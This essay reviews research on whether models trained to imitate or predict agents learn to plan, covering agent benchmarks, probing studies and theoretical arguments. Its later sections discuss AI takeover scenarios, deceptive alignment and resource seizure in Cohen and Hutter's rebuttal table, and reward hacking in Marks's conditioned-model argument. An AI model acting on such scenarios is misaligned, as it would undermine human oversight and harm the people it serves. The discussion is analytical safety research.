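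The other kind starts from real runs, including failed ones. For each step, a language model adds alternatives to the agent's action. The training text lists all the options in random order, followed by the agent's choice and the actual result. It ends with a statement of whether the agent's decision was correct. Because that statement comes last, a model trained on this text learns to predict success from a series of actions, and a user can't request success, as they can with a Decision Transformer.

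The table compares three versions of the model. BrowseComp questions require persistent searching, GAIA tests a wider range of research tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | BrowseComp (English) | BrowseComp (Chinese) | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's general-purpose version, given tools | 0.5 | 13.5 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
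| Text prediction, then fine-tuning on agent runs | 28.6 | 35.6 | 71.8 | 27.0 |
| The same, with 300 billion tokens of agent data in between | 39.9 | 43.3 | 72.8 | 31.5 |

Most of the improvement over the general-purpose version appears in the second row, so fine-tuning on agent runs seems to matter more than the 300 billion tokens. This comparison is only approximate, because the general-purpose version's fine-tuning also differed in other ways. Imitation can therefore turn a model that almost never answers the English BrowseComp questions into one that answers more than a quarter of them.

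The effect of the extra agent data is clearer, because the last two rows share the same fine-tuning. Su and colleagues repeated this comparison with two other sets of fine-tuning data, and the average gain across the four tests was about 6 percentage points each time. The gain on GAIA in the table is one question out of 103.

But the version without the agent data received no other training in its place. The 300 billion tokens also included facts from the web and much longer texts than usual, either of which could help with research questions. A comparison with the same amount of ordinary text would show how much of the gain came from learning how agents behave.

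In a smaller experiment, training on 50 billion tokens of the first kind, which includes the plans nobody carried out, raised the average score on the two BrowseComp tests and GAIA from 41.2% to 47.1%. A mixture of both kinds gave the same score, so the alternatives and verdicts added to real runs gave no clear benefit at that scale. In another experiment, training on complete long runs instead of shortened ones added about 3 points.

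AgentFounder scored 70.0 on ACEBench, which tests the use of more varied tools, compared with 67.2 for Qwen's general-purpose version. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the two models also had different fine-tuning.

### Seventy-eight demonstrations

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on about 3.3 million tokens, roughly one ninety-thousandth of AgentFounder's data. Four PhD students worked with GPT-5, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 78 programming and research tasks, and repeated each task until they succeeded. Only the successful runs, which average 42,400 tokens, entered the data, so this is a form of filtered behaviour cloning.

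Fine-tuning GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on these runs raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 programming runs from another dataset raised the score only to 47.8%, and fine-tuning on either of two other datasets lowered it.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that autonomy comes from carefully chosen demonstrations rather than large amounts of data. Their result shows that a few demonstrations can matter a great deal, but 78 runs are unlikely to have taught GLM-4.5 how to program or do research. Su and colleagues note that the model had seen artificial agent runs earlier in its training. The demonstrations probably taught it when and how to use skills it already had.

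AgencyBench is also close to the training data. It covers the same two fields, and the model took the test using the same command-line program that GPT-5 had used for the demonstrations. To illustrate the demonstrations, Xiao and colleagues give a five-part request for a web version of the board game Gomoku, which closely matches one of the ten test tasks.

Results on seven outside tests of programming and tool use are much less impressive. Xiao and colleagues report an average of 57.2%, but that includes AgencyBench. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores on the seven tests alone.

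| Model | With the command-line program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| GLM-4.5 after 78 demonstrations | 45.6% | 49.7% |

Both models did worse on these tests when they used the program. The demonstrations reduced that loss but otherwise raised the average by only one point, and the score on one test of customer service in a shop fell. The model seems to have learned mainly to work with a particular set of tools, which is useful but is not a general ability to pursue unfamiliar goals.

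These two studies compare different kinds of imitation, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning on the same tasks would have worked better. In the Countdown experiments, the two methods gave similar gains, but both relied on checking which answers were correct.

AgentFounder may have room for similar improvement. In one experiment on the English BrowseComp questions, it answered 31.5% correctly with one attempt and 75.8% correctly in at least one of 16 attempts. The model can often answer questions that it doesn't answer reliably, and a method that learns from outcomes could make the successful sequences of actions more likely.

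### What the networks represent about future steps

Rhyming verse is a good test of internal planning because a line has to lead up to a word that rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyming words before writing the line. When they suppressed the representation of one of these words or inserted another, the model could write a line that led to a different ending. This is strong evidence of look-ahead, since changing the representation of a future word changed the words before it. However, the model had been trained on more than text prediction, and a plan for one line of verse is much shorter than a plan for a research task.

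*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model saw a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and in mazes, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It always reached the goal when it had to collect a key to open a door on the way. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts. In another grid with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this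 sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, associations learned from human text can interfere with a requested goal even when the model is able to reach it.

Probes could recover a rough map from the network's activity before it started reasoning. They located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but were less accurate about walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the recovered map. Some mistakes may therefore come from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Other wrong moves would fit the recovered map by chance, because an open grid often allows two equally good moves.

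The researchers then trained probes to read the model's next ten moves all at once. The table shows how often the best probe got all of the first n moves right. Chance is 0.25ⁿ, since there are four directions.

| Number of moves | All correct | When the probe read the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | After reasoning | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Before reasoning | 0.1% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Before reasoning | 0.006% |

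Before reasoning, the probe decoded the next move correctly only 41.5% of the time. Reasoning makes the next move easier to decode but makes sequences of five or more moves harder. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the network shifts from representing the grid and route broadly to representing the immediate choice.

The results for longer sequences are far above chance, but chance is too low a baseline because it treats each move as unrelated to the one before. An agent crossing a grid often keeps going in the same direction. Suppose it does so half the time. A probe that read only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and predicted the same move four more times would get all five right 0.415 × 0.5⁴ = 2.6% of the time. That is more than 20 times the chance level, without any information about a plan. The remaining difference might come from a plan, or from a map of the grid that the probe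 uses to infer the route. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which is some evidence against the probe inferring the route itself. A probe given only the grid would be a better control.

The network contains some information about its later moves, but Arghal and colleagues did not show that it uses that information to choose the next one. When they replaced activity one layer at a time at the places where their probes had worked, the model's moves did not change. They could change its moves only by replacing activity in every layer at once, either where the network processed the grid or immediately before it produced its answer, and this intervention is too broad to isolate a plan.

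### Playing without written reasoning

If a model has little of its plan inside the network before it starts writing, it may do much of its planning in the written reasoning. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Reason to Play*. They had eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families play simple video games with unknown rules. The objects appeared only as colours and positions, so a model had to discover which one it controlled, what the others did and how to win. There were 12 sets of nine levels, and later levels introduced new rules.

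In the main condition, the models reasoned before each move and could reread their earlier reasoning. One DeepSeek model started a game by considering which coloured object it might be. It moved up, saw the dark blue object move up, and concluded that it controlled that object. It then calculated that a green object was 8 steps away and an orange one 15, and planned to visit the green one first. The models reasoned longest at the start of an attempt and after something new happened, and only briefly while they carried out a plan.

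These models learned new games about as quickly as people did. In a game based on *Zelda*, the best DeepSeek model needed a median of 49 steps to win a level for the first time, and people needed 62. DDQN, a value-learning agent that started without any knowledge of games, needed 23,940. These figures exclude levels that a player never solved. Reinforcement learning alone was far slower than text prediction followed by further training, which suggests that knowledge from text helps a model learn an unfamiliar game.

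In the other condition, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning and left only past observations and actions in the context.

| Model | Levels solved with reasoning | Levels solved without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 19% |
| Range across all eight models | 11–65% | 13–31% |

The weakest model solved 11% of the levels with reasoning and at least 13% without it, so the collapse was not uniform, although Botos and colleagues describe it that way. The stronger models clearly depended on reasoning, which fits both Andreas's argument about fixed computation and the path-finding experiments, where models could look only a few steps ahead without writing anything down.

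The rules for advancing probably make the effect look larger. A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next one, so a model that got stuck early also missed all the later levels. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each level it reaches and stops at its first failure. It will pass 5.5 of the nine levels on average, or 61%. If its chance per level falls to 60%, the average falls to 1.5 levels, or 17%. A moderate loss of ability can therefore produce a drop like DeepSeek V3.2's.

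The experiment also does not separate two effects of turning off reasoning. A model can no longer work out its present move in writing, which would affect planning, and it loses its notes on what it discovered earlier, which would affect memory and learning. Letting the models reason before each move but deleting the reasoning afterwards would separate the two. These models had also learned through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer, so turning this off may put them at a disadvantage that a model trained to act directly would not have.

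Still, the results suggest that much of the successful planning in these games happens across many written steps, with the network computing each one internally. A model that plans this way can pass a behavioural test of planning even if the network contains no complete plan at the start. Finding the plan would require examining the text as well as the network.

However, a model does not always do what its written reasoning describes. After winning a level, some of the Qwen models repeated exactly the same route on their next attempt, even when their reasoning had described a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models rarely did it.

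## Must a good predictor of planners contain a planner?

One argument is that if planning produced the recorded actions, a model that predicts them well enough should contain something like that planning. This argument applies to any such model, whereas experiments on particular models can't show what a much better predictor would contain.

### From imitation to planning

David Krueger's forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives the argument in three steps:

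1. Human decisions come from a process that involves planning. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn a good approximation of this process when it imitates those decisions.
2. The approximation will probably not be exact.
3. The model may therefore plan for something that the recorded people didn't want, which could be dangerous.

Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a limited time ahead. A model trained to predict that person might learn the planning without the limit. Suppose opening a locked gate in the small city takes the equivalent of 10 steps and then saves one step on every walk. A walker who considers only the present walk leaves it shut, while a planner that considers the next 100 walks opens it and saves 90 steps overall. If no recorded walker came across a gate, both kinds of planner fit the data equally well. Krueger worries about instrumental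 goals, such as gaining resources, which help with almost any other aim but often only later.

The first step is most convincing for situations that the data don't cover. The small city has eight squares, eight streets and one closed street at a time, so a model could store the right step for each of the 8 × 7 × 8 = 448 combinations of position, destination and closure. But a 10 × 10 grid has 180 streets, and if each can be open or closed, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible maps. To predict a planner's steps without error on new maps, a model has to work out each step from the map, and a computation that always finds the planner's route does the same job as planning.

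A good predictor of planners may not need to plan, because it rarely has to be right every time. A rule such as "head towards the destination and turn where the way is blocked" might predict 97% of a planner's steps on maps with few closures. Only the other 3% would then train the model to do more than follow this rule. The star-graph models, which copied most steps and guessed the only real choice, show that training can stall at this point. Human planners also make mistakes and often act from habit, so perfect planning would improve predictions of people less than predictions of a search algorithm.

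Krueger raises three doubts of his own. People may act on context that the model lacks, so its solution may look very different from theirs. The model's approximation may be good enough that its mistakes are harmless. Designers could also choose a type of model that can't easily learn to plan. Transformers already have a limit of this kind unless they write out intermediate steps, because they do a fixed amount of computation per output.

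### Whether such planning would be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they had such control. A model that took total control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation, and training pushes the model towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's.

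They respond to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, and the others from Paul Christiano, Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct, and Branwen thinks his scenario is just plausible enough to discuss.

| Argument | Why an imitator might be dangerous | Where Cohen and Hutter say it fails |
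|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Good prediction requires a part that chooses what to think about, and this part could seize resources to predict better | Its choices have only ever affected the computation, so it has no reason to believe they affect the outside world |
| Cartesian demon | The model may believe that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert harmful "mistakes" | It is simpler to assume that the data come directly from a world like ours |
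| Simplicity of optimality (Krueger) | "Achieve X in the best way" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would" | No human has ever acted optimally in the sense of taking over the world, so this explanation doesn't fit the data |
| Character destiny | The model may think it is continuing a story about an AI that takes over | Human authors can describe a takeover but don't know a plan that would work |
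| Rational subroutine | A model that simulates human reasoning about means and ends can do such reasoning itself, and will find that gaining control is useful | Human reasoning is much more limited than this, and nothing carries out a plan just because a simulation produced it |
| Deceptive alignment | A part with its own goals may imitate well during training and pursue those goals afterwards | It has no evidence that it will act in the world later, and training would wear it away because it doesn't improve predictions |

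They are less certain about the last objection, because how training affects such a part depends on the network's design. They also point out that the original argument by Hubinger and colleagues was mainly about reinforcement learning.

Their reply to Krueger is strong where the data distinguish human planning from unlimited planning. If many recorded walkers passed gates and left them shut, a model that always opens them predicts badly, and training will correct it. The reply is weaker where the data don't cover the situation, such as when the model has powers that no human has had. It also assumes that the model imitates well when it acts, but cloned policies can drift into situations where they predict poorly, although a poor imitator may also be less capable of doing harm.

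The disagreement is only partly about whether imitators contain planners. In their reply to the rational subroutine argument, Cohen and Hutter accept that a predictor may need to simulate human means-end reasoning. They compare this to a procedure that is given a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. The procedure might produce a plan for manufacturing computers by sending emails, but nothing happens unless someone or something sends the emails. Current agents often have access to email and other tools, so this step can be easy to add. The claim that the planning would be human-like is therefore the more important part of their reply.

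### Whether human ability sets a limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that training on human records need not limit a model to human ability, since predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the number 3,127 followed by its prime factors, 53 and 59. The author could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that sees 3,127 first has to factor it. Similarly, scientists write up their results after running an experiment, while the model has to predict those results without running it.

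Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. An actor who knows which mistakes a person will make, and performs them on stage, is less error-prone than that person. Yudkowsky also notes that people may spend hours writing a text that the model has to predict one word at a time, with limited computation for each word.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters replied that the comparison makes little sense, because the task of being a human has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that training continues to reward better prediction after a model reaches human level. This is correct, but as another commenter pointed out, we can't infer from the best possible score on a task how close a particular network will get to it. A later review called the question academic, since developers now train language models in other ways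 too.

Better prediction also doesn't automatically make a model's actions better. If someone asks a text predictor to solve a problem, it gives the answer that the author of such a text would probably give, including the mistakes. In a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano agreed that models would become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he also asked whether a model would do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say, which the training task doesn't settle. In the second case, its useful thinking would look more like a human's.

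### Asking for more than the demonstrators achieved

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks (2022) argues that models conditioned on high reward stay close to the best demonstrators. A model trained on human players of the Atari game Breakout and asked for a high score plays like a human who gets a high score. It can't do much better or discover very different strategies. Marks acknowledges that the Decision Transformer sometimes did better when asked for a return higher than any in its training data, but he expects a limit on nearly all tasks unless the model explores.

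Some chess models outplayed the people in their data, so the best recorded performance isn't exactly the limit. But always playing the most likely move can't produce a strategy that no recorded player used, so Marks's argument still applies to new strategies.

One way past the limit is to let the model act and then train it on its own attempts, as the Online Decision Transformer does. Marks discusses three ways to choose the requested reward:

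- ask for a fixed reward
- ask for a reward in a high range of past results, such as the top 5%
- favour higher rewards exponentially, so that a very high reward outweighs how unlikely it is.

He prefers the second because it should change the model's behaviour more gradually. A commenter disagreed and gave the example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its task is scored. Suppose an agent usually scores about 100 and then finds a hack that scores 10,000. The commenter expected the agent to switch to the hack at once, because it learns a model of its environment and so needs only one example to learn that such scores are possible.

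Marks replied that this misunderstands the model, which learns to act as agents did in past episodes that earned the requested reward, not to look for the best way to earn it. The top 5% of 10,000 past episodes is 500 episodes. If only one of them contains the hack, copying the other 499 gives a much better prediction. Marks argues that if the model does plan internally, it should plan to behave in the way that is typical for the requested reward.

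Bayes' rule supports Marks for a perfectly trained model, which would use the hack about once in 500 episodes. But the transition to using the hack regularly may still be fast. If 10,000 new episodes replaced the old ones, about 20 would contain the hack, and these would make up 4% of the new top 500. The next 10,000 episodes would include about 400 hacks, and the 10,000 after that about 8,000. Mixing in the original human data, which Marks suggests, would slow this down. The request also matters, because someone who asked for a score of exactly 10,000 would get the hack immediately.

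Marks is also less worried than Krueger about small errors in a model's planning horizon. He imagines a model that approximates people by planning three steps ahead in a human-like world model. If it started planning four steps ahead, its behaviour might change in unintuitive ways, but he doesn't expect it to look very strange. Krueger's example removes the limit on planning altogether, which could change the model's behaviour much more.

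### Learning what nobody has recorded

People can also go beyond their predecessors by inventing ideas and then building on them. Steven Byrnes's post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that a model can't learn to do this by imitation. A person's brain changes while they learn, but an imitator's weights stay fixed after training. Byrnes argues that the model would have to use its temporary internal activity to reproduce what another learner achieves through millions of weight changes.

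Algorithm distillation does something like this for small tasks, such as finding a hidden square. Byrnes is concerned with much larger bodies of knowledge. In the discussion of his post, he imagines training a language model on data without any linear algebra and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't solve difficult problems that go beyond the textbooks.

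His reason is that each concept builds on others. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to work through such a chain. He thinks writing notes doesn't help, because the model must make sense of them from scratch each time it produces another word, so notes about an unfamiliar subject only add to the textbook material it has to work through.

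One commenter replied that notes can carry results from the last layers back to the first. A model could write an explanation of matrices suited to how it processes text. Its early layers might then form a useful representation of the concept, which later steps could look up much as they use knowledge stored in the weights. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and thought teaching it might require reinforcement learning. But they argued that an AI might automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because people have already developed most of the necessary concepts.

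Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment. The path-finding results partly support the commenter, because writing out the path let models solve much longer problems. But those models had been taught the procedure, and each step needed only a simple lookup, so the results don't show that a model can write notes that make a new concept usable.

Other commenters suggested updating the weights. One pointed to methods from the company Sakana AI that quickly turn a document into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't consider this real continual learning. He also argues that if a program repeatedly collected new data and retrained the model, the continual learning would come from that program and not from imitation. This would limit what imitation can do alone, but it wouldn't prevent someone from using an imitator as the core of a system that keeps learning.

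### What success at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question from the other direction. They start with an agent that succeeds at many goals, whatever its training, and prove that someone could extract an accurate world model from its choices. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The chance that an action leads to a given next state depends only on the present state and doesn't change over time.
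- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a square and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences.
- The agent always takes the same action when the history and goal are the same. On every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This is a limit on its *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best agent.

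Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and P̂ the estimate extracted from the agent. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate therefore becomes more accurate as the agent gets better or handles longer goals.

Suppose ice covers the street north of A1 in the small city, so a step north reaches A2 with probability 0.7. To learn this probability from the agent, we can let it choose between two goals:

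- step north first, then return to A1 and try the northern step ten times, reaching A2 at most k times
- step east first, then make the same ten tries, reaching A2 more than k times.

The first step only shows which goal the agent has chosen and doesn't count as a try. The agent can't influence how many tries succeed, so the best choice is the goal with the better odds.

| k | Chance of reaching A2 at most k times | Chance of reaching A2 more than k times | Best first step |
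|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | East |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | East |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | North |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | North |

The best agent switches from east to north at k = 7. Richens and colleagues subtract one half from the switching point and divide by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. With 100 tries, the agent would switch at 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. Repeating this for every action and every pair of squares gives a complete map with its probabilities.

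The method also works with an imperfect agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose a goal that is only half as likely to be achieved as the better one. At k = 6 and k = 7, it could choose either goal, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

Each try uses two subgoals and the first step uses one, so ten tries require 21 subgoals. For a goal of this length, the theorem limits a perfect agent's error to 0.145. The limit is the same for an agent that handles goals with 201 subgoals but succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent. An agent can still fail to learn about rare events, however. If P is 0.01, even a perfect agent that handles goals with 201 subgoals has an error limit of about 0.01, which is as large as P.

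Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as one would expect from the theorem.

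### From a world model to a planner

The theorem requires success at many goals, so it doesn't apply to every model that predicts one agent's data well. A clone of walkers who always go north to the café predicts them perfectly but can't reach C1 on request. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it only has to choose the best immediate outcome. Its choices can be perfect without revealing anything about the probabilities.

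The result does matter for imitation when the recorded agent itself succeeds at many goals. If a model chose the same action as that agent for every goal used in the proof, someone could extract the same map from the model. But these goals are long and unusual, so they would rarely appear in real records. A model could predict the agent's actions for them badly with almost no effect on its average training loss.

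Even when the theorem applies, it shows that the agent has a world model, not that it has a planning procedure. In principle, an agent could choose its actions from an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history. Someone could extract an accurate world model from the table, even though the agent looks up each action without comparing possible plans. Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

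The guarantee is also limited to new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Reaching new goals in an unchanged environment requires less causal knowledge. For example, if the street and the café's tables always become wet together, the agent can plan without learning whether one makes the other wet. It would need to know this to predict whether the street would still get wet if someone covered the tables. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which a reader of text or a player of most video games doesn't.

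The theorem therefore supports part of Krueger's argument. An agent that succeeds at enough long goals must have learned how its environment works, but it could still choose its actions without planning. For realistic numbers of goals and maps, a complete table would be far too large to store. Plausible alternatives are some form of planning and simpler rules that work most of the time. Evidence of look-ahead inside the chess engine Leela suggests that a network can combine the two.
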